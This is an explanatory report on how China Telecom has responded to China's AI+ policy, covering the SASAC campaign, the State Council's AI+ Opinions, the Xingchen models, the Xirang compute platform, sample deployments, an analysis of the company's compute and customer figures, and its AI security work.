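# China Telecom's response to China's "AI+" policy

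## What is the AI+ policy, and why does it concern China Telecom?

AI+, also written "AI Plus" or "Artificial Intelligence+", is the Chinese government's policy of bringing artificial intelligence into industry, science, consumption, public services and government. Officials add the name of a sector after the plus, as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus farming. Most of the policy is about spreading the technology through the economy, but it also covers the models, data, chips and computing power this requires. The phrase entered the government's annual work report in March 2024. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a full policy document, the AI+ Opinions.

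China Telecom is one of China's three big state-controlled telecommunications operators, alongside China Mobile and China Unicom. It sells mobile and broadband connections and rents out computing power through its cloud business, Tianyi Cloud. AI+ matters to China Telecom partly because it runs the kind of data centres and networks the government wants more of. The company also belongs to the central government through a parent group, and the government's agency for state companies had already started an AI+ campaign before the cabinet put its policy in writing.

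### The company and its owner

The name "China Telecom" refers to both a parent group and a listed company. The parent is a central state-owned enterprise, meaning the central government owns it. The listed company, China Telecom Corporation Limited, trades in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The summary of its 2025 annual report, *中國電信股份有限公司 2025 年年度報告摘要* (2026), puts the parent's stake at 63.90%, or 58.5 billion of 91.5 billion shares. State investment companies from Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Fujian together hold nearly another 10%. Outside investors own part of the rest, and the company publishes audited accounts for them. The same reports include counts of AI models, customers and computing capacity, but these are management's own figures.

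Tianyi Cloud is part of the listed company and brought in 120.7 billion yuan in 2025, about a quarter of the company's service revenue of 485.4 billion. The company's English filings call it "China Telecom Cloud", but China Daily (2024) reported that its official English name had become "State Cloud", which is closer to how the business presents itself in China. The same article also reported that the government had pushed 36 central state-owned enterprises to build cloud platforms for 40 industries, and that 24 of the 40 ran on China Telecom's infrastructure. Other state companies were therefore already among its main customers when the AI+ policy was introduced.

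The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) was behind that push. Founded in 2003, it ranks as a ministry and acts as the state's shareholder in the central enterprises. SASAC evaluates the companies' performance and can appoint and dismiss their senior managers, according to *China's top SOE supervisor*, a Geopolitechs commentary on the commission's AI training for executives. These powers as owner give its requests more weight than those of an ordinary regulator.

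### The slogan and the campaign

SASAC was the first to use the phrase "AI+". On 24 January 2024 its spokesman, Zhuang Shuxin, told a press conference that the commission would carry out an "AI+" special action, according to *国资委频频点题人工智能 鼓励“国家队”带头加速布局AI产业* (谢 and 寇, 2024) in the Securities Daily. On 19 February it called the central enterprises to a meeting on AI, where its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told them to play a larger part in the field. *SOEs' AI push may transform industries* (Zhong, 2024) reports that the companies were told to include AI in their overall planning, build intelligent computing centres faster, assemble high-quality datasets that combine several kinds of material, and put their resources where the need and their own advantages were greatest.

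The government then submitted its work report to the national legislature on 5 March 2024, and Xinhua's *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024) highlighted the new phrase the same day. In the official English text, Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government (II)* (2024), the promise to "launch an AI Plus initiative" takes up one clause in a section on the digital economy, with no target or date. In the next paragraph, on data and digital infrastructure, the government promises to work faster on "a nationally unified computing system", which is closer to what China Telecom sells.

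By that time the company had already replied to SASAC. In a statement reported on 28 February in Global Times' *SOEs ramp up AI deployment as government calls for industry upgrades* (2024), it stressed the leading role of central enterprises and pointed to Xingchen, its family of general AI models, which it had released in 2023 and made open source at the end of January. In a post on its website on 1 March, Tianyi Cloud (天翼云, 2024) cited the February meeting, called itself the "national team" of cloud services, and described its existing platforms, models and customer projects, including Xirang, a platform for pooling and renting out computing power. The post does not use the term AI+. Two years later, China Telecom's annual report put Xirang at the centre of the cloud system through which the company says it carries out AI+, so at least part of the programme existed before it was called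 AI+.

SASAC continued to press central enterprises to adopt AI between the work report and the Opinions. In October 2024 it opened an AI training course for their heads, technology chiefs and personnel managers, and a senior China Telecom executive was among the speakers from five companies at the opening. On 19 February 2025, exactly a year after the first meeting, it held another meeting, specifically on the AI+ special action. According to Global Times' *China's central SOEs forge ahead 'AI+' transformation* (2025), SASAC told the companies to look for uses of AI with strategic importance, good economic returns and a close link to people's daily lives. It also told them to raise investment and make AI a priority in their company plans for 2026 to 2030. The timing was favourable because more than 20 central enterprises had just connected their systems to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese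 AI developer, according to a press count that its compilers called incomplete.

In July 2025, a month before the cabinet issued the Opinions, China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, described work the company was already doing under the AI+ name. According to China Daily, he said it had joined with more than 30 central enterprises, including the oil group Sinopec and the train maker CRRC, under SASAC's guidance, and had opened an "AI+" demonstration base for such companies. Much of what China Telecom counts as its response to AI+ was therefore a response to the 2024 slogan and its owner's campaign, not to the Opinions.

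### The AI+ Opinions

The State Council (2025) completed the AI+ policy document on 21 August 2025 and published it on 26 August as Document No. 11 of that year. It put the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, in charge of overall coordination. It addressed the document to provincial governments and central ministries and did not name any company.

The Opinions have six fields of action:

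- science and technology, including AI-driven research and large scientific models;
- industry, which here takes in farming and services as well as factories;
- consumption, from AI assistants to cars, phones and household robots;
- people's livelihoods, meaning work, education, health and care;
- governance, covering city management, public safety and the environment;
- global cooperation, with open-source technology and help for poorer countries.

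The State Council wants AI to be broadly and deeply integrated with all six areas by 2027, with a penetration rate above 70% for new-generation smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. By 2030, it wants that rate above 90% and the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth. The 2035 goal, which has no numerical target, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

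The two percentages concern how widely the country uses such devices and agents, and they are not quotas for any company. The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese text, 国务院 (2025), uses one term for both years, 应用普及率, roughly the rate at which use has become general. The Chinese text also includes "and the like" after devices and agents, which is missing from both this translation and the government's own English summary, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025). The State Council doesn't give a denominator, so the 70% could be a share of people, households, firms or devices in use. Nobody can say on this basis whether China Telecom has met the goal, though a company that sells phones, home devices and AI agents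 can help to raise the rate.

Point 9 is much more directly relevant to the company. It concerns "intelligent compute", which the translators explain as computing power designed and optimised for training and running AI models. The State Council wants progress on AI chips and their software, and on very large computing clusters. It wants a better national layout of computing sites, using the hubs of "East-West Compute Transfer", a scheme for building data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve the crowded east coast. It also wants data, compute, electricity and networks to be planned together. Its other aims are close to what a cloud company might sell: connections between computing sites, better matching of supply and demand, new ways of operating the infrastructure, and standardised cloud services that can grow with demand. The resulting supply should be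 accessible to all, easy to use, cost-effective, environmentally friendly and secure.

Tianyi Cloud had used language similar to point 9 a year and a half earlier, when its March 2024 post presented Xirang as a remedy for computing power that was unevenly spread and badly matched to demand. The company and the cabinet were probably both drawing on existing official ideas, since that month's work report had already promised a unified national computing system. Because Tianyi Cloud already described Xirang in these terms, it needed no new product to claim a place under the Opinions.

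Point 9 sets no quantity of compute, so it offers no yardstick for a supplier either. Companies and ministries usually count capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) calculations per second, and the figure describes a theoretical peak, not work done. It also means little without the numerical precision, since the same chip can perform more calculations per second when each number takes up fewer bits. The common reference in China is FP16, in which a number takes up 16 bits. China Telecom's annual report summary shows how easily this gets lost. It states FP16 when it cites 94.4 EFLOPS of compute available for scheduling at the three big operators together, but gives no precision for the 46 EFLOPS that it reports as its own. (Its gloss on the unit is also wrong, by a factor of a hundred.)

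In point 14, on security, the State Council calls for stronger protection of algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications, and lists opaque models, hallucinations (false output presented as fact) and algorithmic bias as risks to prevent. It also calls for advance assessment, monitoring, warning and emergency response, with rules graded by type and level of risk. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety from accidents and security against attack, so the point covers unreliable models as well as intruders. All of this applies to China Telecom, which operates computing centres and builds models, but only as a general direction, because point 14 contains no technical standards or penalties.

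In its annual report summary, China Telecom lists the Opinions as one of seven new rules and policies of 2025, alongside measures on satellite phones and value-added tax, and commits to carrying out all seven. This formal commitment is rather thin, and SASAC's instructions were more specific.

### Supplier and user

SASAC wants central enterprises to both supply and use AI. *央企深入推进“AI+”专项行动,助力国家智算基础设施建设和产业升级* (文, 2025), an account of the commission's March 2025 briefing, lists three roles for them: important suppliers of national intelligent computing infrastructure, pioneers in applying AI across industries, and organisers of the industry as a whole. Zhang Yuzhuo repeated these roles almost word for word at another meeting on the campaign in February 2026. SASAC also called at that meeting for more "effective investment" in computing power and for joint planning of compute and electricity,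 according to *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026).

The three telecoms operators are the obvious suppliers, and 文 names them as the companies building up intelligent compute for other industries. In January 2026 Pang Xiaogang, a vice-chairman of SASAC, called for faster construction of the national computing network and of "domestically developed" clusters, and for more efficient and intensive use of them (Zhong, 2026, *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push*). Two months later SASAC said that the AI computing capacity built by central enterprises had grown 17 times in two years. China Services Info's *Central SOEs make strides in AI and quantum tech* reports this figure but does not give the starting capacity.

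SASAC tracks the use of AI by counting "scenarios", which are particular applications in a company's work, such as planning drone routes to inspect power lines. It reported more than 500 in March 2025 and more than 1,000 in January 2026. Because a scenario can be large or small, these totals are a poor measure of how much work AI does. SASAC has also published shorter lists of uses that it considers strategic and valuable. The first, described in Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025), had 40 entries and appeared in August 2025, around the time of the Opinions. 陈's *央企“AI+”专项行动落地百个标杆场景* (2026) reports that by September 2026 SASAC was referring to a hundred benchmark scenarios.

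China Telecom must use AI in its own networks, shops and customer service. It can also sell compute and models to the power companies, railway builders and oil groups that have the same instructions from the same owner, SASAC. Those instructions therefore probably created some of the demand that China Telecom reports under AI+. That demand is real, but it is weaker evidence of commercial appeal than orders from private firms that can choose their suppliers freely.

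In June 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecoms, added a 2026–2028 plan for the sector. Xinhua's *China issues three-year plan to boost AI integration with information, communications sector* (2026) lists its 2028 goals as more than 30 high-value uses of AI, networks that largely begin to run themselves, and access to computing power within one millisecond across at least 75% of metropolitan areas. China Policy's *MIIT sets three year AI+ telecoms plan* describes the aim as making telecoms networks both users and suppliers of AI, the same two roles SASAC had given China Telecom and other state-owned enterprises.

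## What did China Telecom announce under AI+?

China Telecom's first AI+ plan, which it called "1+1+1+M+N", covered both supplying AI and using it. Tang Ke, an executive vice-president, presented it in Barcelona on 4 March 2025 during the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair, according to sponsored text in Mobile World Live. The formula is hard to guess, but there is a key to it in a footnote to China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, published three weeks later:

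- the first 1 is an "intelligent cloud" base, the computing power and software on which AI runs;
- the second is a base of general-purpose models, the Xingchen family;
- the third is a data base, in the sense of a stock of material for training models;
- M is the number of large models the company uses itself;
- N is the number of industry models, each adapted to one sector or task.

The same announcement has figures for both letters: 13 internal models and more than 50 industry models. China Telecom said it had completed the plan in 2024. The number of industry models kept rising after that, so "completed" can only mean that every part of the plan existed.

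Xingchen handles text, speech and images. Its language models are called TeleChat, and the paper *TeleChat*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, describes early versions with 7 billion and 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. By March 2025 the company was reporting a trillion-parameter system and a speech model that could follow Chinese, English and 50 dialects mixed together. It calls Xingchen open source, which is true in a limited sense. Anyone can download the finished version from April 2025, but the developer documented none of the training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *TeleChat* entry, so outsiders can run the model but can't check what it learned from. China Telecom cited a ranking by the research firm IDC that put it sixth in China for large-model applications.

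### The five-part cloud and the new strategy

The March 2025 announcement also contained the outline of a second scheme, a service for government and business customers that combined computing power, platform, data, models and applications. Ke Ruiwen set it out at a conference in Fuzhou on 30 April as the next stage for 天翼云, the Chinese name of Tianyi Cloud. By August the company was calling the system complete. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) goes through it layer by layer:

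- **Computing power:** processors for AI and for general, scientific and quantum computing.
- **Platform:** software that assigns this capacity to jobs and gives developers tools to train and run models.
- **Data:** the company's own, open and third-party datasets, with over 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) for general models and further material from 14 industries.
- **Models:** Xingchen, general models from other developers, and industry models.
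- **Applications:** finished products and agents, for households as well as for offices and factories.

Much of this repeats the earlier plan in a different order. The main change is commercial. Customers can now rent each layer as a service, and the models need not be China Telecom's own. The company had already adapted its cloud to DeepSeek's models by early 2025. In August 2026, China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reported that Xingchen TokenHub, the company's online store for AI models, offered 142 of them. A customer can therefore count towards the company's AI business without using its own Xingchen models.

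China Telecom also changed its corporate strategy from "Cloudification and Digital Transformation" to "Cloudification, Digital Transformation and AI for ..." when it announced its results on 14 August 2025, twelve days before the State Council published the AI+ Opinions. The Chinese term for the addition, 智惠, combines the characters for intelligence and benefit and sounds like the ordinary word for wisdom, though English readers could take "AI for Good" as a promise to prevent harm. Ke explained that the gains from AI should reach more industries and households, which is very close to the purpose of AI+.

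### Work with central state-owned enterprises

China Telecom ran a separate programme for other central enterprises, which Ke had described in July 2025. Its more than 30 partners included Sinopec, CRRC and China Logistics Group, as Ma reported in *China Telecom unveils major AI strategy* (2025). By March 2026 the company was also leading work on a shared pool of computing power for state-owned firms and on a "trusted data space", a system for exchanging data under agreed controls. It has said less about the demonstration base in Tianjin, which it mentions in the results announcements without listing any projects or users.

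China Telecom's *中國電信股份有限公司 2025 年可持續發展（ESG）報告* (2026) describes an AI system for CRRC that covers design, production lines, fault detection and energy use. To save energy, more than 100 small models analyse the data, a large model selects the adjustments, and control software makes them. China Telecom says the system cuts energy use by 5% to 8% and can locate a fault within a minute, but it gives no baseline for either result. CRRC could still check the energy saving on its meters.

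China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* contains the broadest claim about this programme, "an AI penetration rate of 85% in state-owned central enterprises". The company doesn't define the rate there or in its Chinese annual report summary. The figure could be the share of all central enterprises that use any AI, or the share that buy AI from China Telecom. Elsewhere in the announcement, the company uses "penetration" for the share of its own subscribers who have 5G or gigabit broadband, so the 85% may be the share of its central-enterprise customers that have taken at least one AI product, though this is a guess. On any of these readings, a firm with one small trial could count the same as a firm that had rebuilt its operations around AI.

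### AI inside the company

The 13 internal models of 2024 were used in customer service, network operations and offices. In mid-2025 China Telecom counted applications instead of models, and reported more than 160 AI applications in 21 areas of its business. One was a marketing agent that suggests sales opportunities and products to about 60,000 frontline staff. It handled over 20 million "calls" a month, which probably means requests to the software, not telephone calls. If so, staff used it regularly, averaging about 330 requests each a month, or roughly 15 per working day.

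China Telecom reported 9.8% fewer fault tickets on its networks and a 13% cut in the time taken to process them. These figures are more useful than the rounder ones in its annual results, where the company said AI had improved the handling of network faults by 30% in 2024. It gave the same figure for 2025 without saying whether the second gain came on top of the first.

By March 2026 China Telecom had more than 250 applications, now sorted into five areas: customer service, marketing, operations, research and development, and management. AI was writing 40% of the company's code, and China Telecom credited it with a 20% rise in research and development efficiency. In August 2026 the company reported more than 1.4 billion yuan in cumulative cost cuts and efficiency gains. That equals about 0.6% of its operating expenses for the first half of 2026 alone, which were 237.5 billion yuan. AI is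 widely used inside China Telecom, but by the company's own figures it has not yet changed operating costs much.

### Industry models, agents and customers

The N in the formula became the company's most quoted measure of progress. It has published these totals:

| Published | Industry models | Agents | Customers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | over 50 | none given | over 10,000 |
| August 2025 | over 80 | over 30 | over 20,000 |
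| March 2026 | over 110 | over 350 | over 37,000 |
| August 2026 | no new total | over 420 | no new total |

Between August 2025 and March 2026, the number of models rose by about two fifths, while the number of agents rose more than tenfold. An agent usually takes much less work to build than a model, because a developer can build many agents on one model by giving each its own instructions, data and tools. The jump may therefore reflect a change in the product more than a tenfold rise in effort. In August 2026 the company added another category, 102 industry "Skills", and Ke's statement to shareholders no longer included a total for models or customers.

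China Telecom doesn't say what qualifies as a separate model, so a light adaptation of Xingchen could count the same as a newly trained system. The totals also cover all models the company has "developed", some of which may no longer be in use.

"Served" is even less precise. In the annual report summary, China Telecom says that one farming model, Shennong No. 1, serves more than 50,000 agricultural businesses and cooperatives, although its total for all industry customers is 37,000. The figures can both be right if the company counts whoever signs the contract, such as a local government, as the customer and the farms as users. The company also says that its emergency-management model serves 176 cities and its local governance model serves over 10,000 "grids", the small districts into which Chinese officials divide neighbourhoods.

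The customer series is good evidence that China Telecom is selling more AI to more organisations, but it doesn't measure how much any of them use it. The number of people a system is said to serve can also be much larger than the number who use it. Peking University First Hospital has a Xingchen-based system that advises patients on which department to visit, and China Telecom says it has served two million residents. China Telecom also reports just over 1,000 consultations a day, a rate that would take more than five years to reach two million. The two million figure is most likely the population of the area.

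### Two deployments

Two cases in the GSMA's *Operator Best Practices* (2025) have enough detail to examine. The GSMA is the mobile operators' trade association. The accounts come from the companies themselves and describe future plans in the first person.

The first is a model for environmental officials in Hebei, the province around Beijing. It combines air-quality readings, factory emissions and weather data, and uses an atmospheric model called STILT to estimate where pollution came from. Officials can question it by voice through an animated assistant. Another function checks whether a factory has broken the rules, finds the relevant legal clause and calculates a fine from the concentration and duration of the emissions. The main users are the environment bureaus of two cities, Baoding and Handan.

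China Telecom reports that the model traces pollution sources with 90% accuracy and has halved emergency response times. The company doesn't explain how it tested the accuracy, and another reported result, a 40% increase in the "transparency and efficiency" of law enforcement, can't be measured as a single quantity. The most informative figure is the 1,974 uses logged since the trial version went out to cities and counties. Even if Baoding and Handan accounted for all of them, that is an average of fewer than 1,000 each. Officials have tried the system, but this is weak evidence for the claim that it has transformed pollution control.

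The second case, Wendao, has many more users. China Telecom's Shandong branch built it for older people who order taxis by telephone because they don't use smartphone apps. They often can't say exactly where they are, so drivers go to the wrong place or cancel. With the caller's permission, Wendao gets a rough position from the mobile network. It then uses a language model to ask about nearby landmarks until it can place the caller, for instance, across the road from a particular restaurant. The company claims accuracy to within five metres without satellite positioning or a data connection. Wendao offers the order to drivers within three to five kilometres, texts the number plate to the passenger, and connects passenger and driver by phone when the car is close.

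The service began in two cities in Shandong and one in Heilongjiang. GSMA says it has served nearly 1.5 million users and that a single smaller city generates 5,000 to 10,000 orders a day. At that rate one city would reach 1.5 million orders in five to ten months, so the total may count rides rather than people. Wendao is a very small business, with expected revenue of one to three million yuan a year per city, or less than one yuan per ride. But it is probably the better example of what a telecoms operator can add to AI, because it depends on network location data that most AI developers don't have.

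### AI safety

China Telecom's safety work has grown alongside its sales of agents. In August 2025 it announced what it called China's first open-source "security guardrail" for large models, a layer of checks around a model that tries to block harmful requests and unsafe answers. The company called the guardrail's protection industry-leading but gave no test result.

In September 2025, China Telecom released a white paper on the security of AI agents. Its partners included Huawei, Ant Group, Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's news item *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). The white paper groups risks by whether they arise when an agent takes in information, plans, learns and remembers, or acts. It proposes 33 measures and divides responsibility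 for them among those who design, deploy and operate agents.

By March 2026 China Telecom was selling a security service for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source program that can operate a computer for its user. It was also promoting OpenClaw, which it credited with more than 60,000 new cloud-computer activations, so it has a commercial reason to make agents safe enough for cautious customers. In August 2026 China Telecom added a store of vetted Skills and claimed over 97% "protection accuracy" for its own office agent, again without describing the test.

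Nearly all of China Telecom's measures on AI risk concern misuse and security. Its ESG report names contaminated data and the spread of false information through AI-generated content as risks, which the company addresses with guardrails and tools for detecting fakes. It won a deepfake-detection contest in 2025 at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, which is some outside evidence of the quality of its detection work. The company also has an internal standard for evaluating generative AI and says it follows the national rules on research ethics.

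That list omits the wider risks of advanced AI, such as systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend or that people can no longer reliably control. The white paper comes closest to addressing them, because an agent can plan badly or take a harmful action without an attacker, and limits on what it may do would help in either case. But the paper treats this as a product security problem. Guardrails and vetted Skills do little to show whether a more capable model would behave as intended when nobody was checking.

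## Does China Telecom supply computing power as a public utility?

China Telecom describes its computing power as a service for everyone, but it rents it out commercially as a cloud provider. At a conference in Fuzhou in April 2025, Ke Ruiwen promised to make Tianyi Cloud the "national cloud", according to a newspaper feature. Eleven months later, China Telecom told shareholders that the national cloud was fully built. In its posts, Tianyi Cloud calls Xirang a national platform that serves "the whole of society" and promises computing power that is 普惠, meaning both widely available and affordable. A profile in the World Internet Conference's *Growth Potential award-winning enterprise* (2026) uses similar wording in English, referring to "inclusive AI infrastructure services for society as a whole".

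Tianyi Cloud used this language well before it appeared in point 9 of the AI+ Opinions. When it opened a cluster in Shanghai in March 2024, it described the centre as "public" and its supply as 普惠. "Public" can mislead here, because in the cloud business a public cloud is one that many paying customers share, and the term implies neither public funding nor a right to service.

The comparison of computing power to water and electricity comes mostly from people outside China Telecom. Li Jie, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, made it in June 2023, when the academy and China Telecom launched a joint scheduling platform. *CAICT, China Telecom Unveil Country's First National Computing Power Scheduling Platform* (Liao, 2023) reported Li as saying that a connected national network could make computing power usable like water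 and electricity. A year later Tianyi Cloud posted an article in which an outside analyst wrote that Xirang was turning this ideal into reality. In January 2026 Huang Daiyong, the head of a computing centre project in Guizhou, used the comparison in People's Daily, which did not name Huang's employer.

The closest thing to a company statement is a preview of the Fuzhou exhibition that is labelled as an advertisement. It advertises a display of computing power that is ready to use like water and electricity. Tianyi Cloud therefore uses the comparison in its marketing, but this is not a commitment to operate as a utility.

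### How Xirang runs a job

Xirang works like a booking system for machines that stand in many places and belong to many owners. Technical accounts by Tianyi Cloud and its product guide describe roughly this sequence:

1. Owners connect their machines. A "compute plug-in" presents each owner's hardware or cloud to Xirang in a standard form, and a gateway gives customers a secure route to it.
2. The customer specifies what the job needs, such as a region, a type of chip or a cost. Xirang can give priority to speed, price, short delays or low carbon emissions, or strike a balance.
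3. Xirang checks the current state of the machines and network links. It uses a common measure of computing power to compare unlike chips, and then assigns the combination that fits best.
4. The network carries the customer's data to the chosen site.
5. The job runs there. During long training runs the software saves its progress, so that a run can resume after a fault. Tianyi Cloud (天翼云, 2024) says this has cut recovery time from hours to minutes.

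In September 2025 Tianyi Cloud launched this service in Chongqing, in the south-west. Chongqing Daily reported that local customers could now use the big clusters in Beijing and Shanghai, as well as machines in Hami, in the far western region of Xinjiang, with a network delay of about 20 milliseconds. Xirang sends the customers' computing work to those machines.

But computing power is much less uniform than electricity. Software for one maker's chips often won't run on another's without changes, and it may run slowly even then. In April 2025 China Telecom tried to hide these differences with a new design for Xirang called Triless. The name refers to three things customers should no longer have to think about: the chips, the software framework for training and running models, and the developer's tools. Under this design, adapting the software is Tianyi Cloud's job instead of the customer's.

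Large datasets also take time to move over long distances. Huang wrote that a company near Guangzhou could send a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data to Guizhou in a few minutes. The same article describes a trial of optical channels on that route, carrying 400 and 800 gigabits per second. At 400 gigabits per second, a petabyte takes about five and a half hours, so sending it in a few minutes would require giving one customer dozens of channels at once. Remote computing is easier to sell for jobs that use little data, or data already stored near the machines.

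Tianyi Cloud's option to schedule jobs by carbon efficiency was probably still fairly basic in 2025. The company had named the option in August 2024, but in 2025 it offered a research grant to study how much electricity AI jobs and data transfers use, and to develop an algorithm that would send less urgent jobs to sites with renewable power. It hoped to install the results in Xirang.

### Sites and chips

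Tianyi Cloud calls its network of AI computing sites "2+3+7+X". The 2 most likely stands for the clusters of ten thousand processors in Beijing and Shanghai, and the 3 for centres in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Ningxia, where clean energy is plentiful. The X covers smaller sites, which Tianyi Cloud said were in more than 280 cities and over 1,000 "edge" locations close to users. The 7 is less clear but probably refers to regional centres, since Tianyi Cloud also listed Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui in July 2024.

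The two big clusters matter because training a large model takes thousands of processors working on the same task and constantly exchanging results. The Shanghai cluster opened on 22 March 2024, in a centre planned for 15,000 processors, with eight partners as its first users. Tianyi Cloud says both clusters are liquid-cooled, built with Chinese chips, and were the first of their kind in the country to go into actual operation.

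China Telecom also offers foreign chips. In March 2025 Tianyi Cloud was advertising mainstream processors from China and abroad. A slide by Zhang in *China Telecom's practice of AI in the network* lists the American chipmaker Nvidia alongside Huawei's Ascend and three other Chinese suppliers. China Telecom's capacity totals don't separate Chinese chips from foreign ones, so the two clusters don't show how much of the whole fleet uses Chinese chips.

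In February 2025 Tianyi Cloud adapted DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models to run on Chinese chips, and said it was the first telecoms operator's cloud to offer them on an entirely Chinese system. It then helped Sinopec install the full 671-billion-parameter R1, and did the same for the Dongguan city government on Ascend hardware. This showed that Chinese chips could run a leading model for customers, but it was little evidence that they could train one, which is harder because a fault or a slow machine can hold up thousands of others.

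The evidence on training is now stronger. On 4 December 2026 IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, reported that China Telecom had six Chinese-made clusters of ten thousand processors. It had trained its Xing-4.1 model on one of them, using Ascend 910C chips and Huawei's MindSpore software. Ke's slogan for this is "national chips train national models".

China Telecom is also buying more equipment. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026) describes a tender for about 5,248 AI servers for "supernodes", which link the chips in many servers so closely that they work as one large unit. Up to five suppliers can win contracts. The state-run newspaper presents the tender as a sign that China doesn't depend on American chips, but the winners had not yet been named, and the contracts will be better evidence of whether that is true.

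### How much of the capacity is its own?

China Telecom usually advertises the combined total of its own compute and accessed compute, which belongs to partners. It also reports its own compute separately, so subtracting that from the total gives an estimate of the partners' share.

| Published | Total (EFLOPS) | Own (EFLOPS) | Partners, by subtraction | Partners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 62 | 35 | 27 | 44% |
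| August 2025 | 77 | 43 | 34 | 44% |
| March 2026 | 91 | 46 | 45 | 49% |

Partners therefore supplied nearly half of the advertised capacity and 18 of the 29 EFLOPS added between the first and last rows. This fits a platform that pools its partners' machines, but the advertised total is about twice what China Telecom owns.

The last two rows are less certain than the first. In August 2025 China Telecom said the 77 EFLOPS covered general, scientific and quantum computing as well as AI, while the 43 covered AI alone. Some of the 34 EFLOPS difference could therefore be the company's own machines for other kinds of work. In March 2026 it gave the 91 EFLOPS as the total "to date", but the 46 appears in its review of 2025 and may be a year-end figure. If China Telecom added its own machines in early 2026, the partners' true share was below 49%.

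In February and March 2025, Tianyi Cloud gave its own compute as 22 EFLOPS, although the group reported 35 for the end of 2024. Both sets of figures imply 27 EFLOPS from partners, so the whole difference is in the company's own machines. Tianyi Cloud said in one post that Xirang had "connected" 22 EFLOPS of its own compute, and in another that Tianyi Cloud had built that amount. Given this wording, the other 13 EFLOPS probably belonged to other parts of China Telecom and were not yet on the platform, although the 22 could also have been an old figure. If those 13 EFLOPS were not on the platform, customers could reach 49 EFLOPS through Xirang at the time, not 62, and partners owned 55% of it.

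Comparisons with national totals are even less reliable. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) cites a ministry figure of 90 EFLOPS for all of China's intelligent compute at the end of 2024. By that figure, China Telecom owned 39% of the total and its platform reached 69%, which seems too high for a country with several other large cloud companies. Local figures don't fit the national total either. People's Daily gave Guizhou 150 EFLOPS in January 2026, and 廉 (2026) gives Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, 125, with AI machines making up over 90% of both. Growth may explain part of this, but the sources probably also count at different precisions or include capacity still under construction.

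None of these figures measures use, since a cluster counts the same whether it is fully booked or idle. Tianyi Cloud gives uneven use as one of the reasons for building Xirang. For a service meant to match supply with demand, the share of capacity in use would be more informative than the total.

### What different users get

Companies can rent processors alone or with software for training and running models, and those without their own AI tools can start from a ready-made model. Tianyi Cloud also sells a server with DeepSeek installed, for customers who want to keep everything on their own premises. In April 2025 China Telecom started a cooperation plan to share compute and tools with developers, companies and research institutions, and said the high cost of computing power was one of the problems it would address.

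City governments use Xirang to build local versions of the platform. In Suzhou Industrial Park, a large business district near Shanghai, officials wanted to pool the area's scattered computing power so that firms could use it on demand and pay online. Tianyi Cloud built them a system with a shared entry point for suppliers and users, a scheduling centre and a trading centre. Shenzhen, Beijing and Shanghai also have city networks based on Xirang. These local networks come closest to a public service, but in Suzhou the district decided to provide the service and Tianyi Cloud was the contractor.

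Tianyi Cloud provides universities with a research environment that has scientific software already installed. It includes the Xirang research assistant, which has offered DeepSeek's models since early 2025. At one institution, Xirang connected different departments' machines and a supercomputing platform so that researchers could use them as one system. Tianyi Cloud says it serves hundreds of research teams this way, but that is a small part of Chinese academic research.

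The company also funds research through a programme with the Chinese Institute of Electronics. Its ten set topics for 2025 included detecting slow machines during training, moving software to different processors and improving image quality on cloud computers (desktops that run in a data centre). Most topics require a patent, a paper or a working prototype. Several would directly improve Tianyi Cloud's products, so the programme is closer to commissioned research than to general support for science.

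Students can get free compute through the Xirang Cup, a university AI contest that China Telecom and Huawei launched in September 2024 under the guidance of SASAC and two ministries. Teams work on making AI software run faster on Chinese chips, or on building applications for large models. Tianyi Cloud promised the best teams access to Xirang and its Chinese-made clusters, expert advice and a fast track to jobs. More than 3,800 teams had entered by March 2025. The contest gives students hardware they could rarely afford. It also gives the organisers programmers who can use Chinese chips, which matters to Huawei in particular because it sells such chips and needs developers to write software for them.

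Central state-owned enterprises have a separate arrangement for sharing computing power. In August 2024, Tianyi Cloud described a platform that connected machines belonging to several of these companies so that one could use another's spare capacity. The shared pool that China Telecom was leading by March 2026 appears to extend the same idea. Sharing could cut waste, since each company would otherwise have to buy enough machines for its busiest days. But the pool is only for companies owned by the central government, and China Telecom's annual report summary gives neither its size nor the terms on which members share.

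### The utility test

A water or electricity company usually has to connect anyone in its area, at prices that a regulator sets or approves. China Telecom partly resembles such a utility, mainly because it connects many suppliers and sells to many kinds of customer. But there is little sign that it differs from other cloud companies in how it sets prices or whom it must serve.

Access to the main service is fairly open, and China Telecom lists businesses, AI firms, schools and research bodies among its compute customers. But selling computing power on the market doesn't make it accessible to all, since a small firm needs money and technical skill to use a cluster. One of the container products in Tianyi Cloud's guide requires knowledge of Kubernetes, a specialist system for managing software across many machines.

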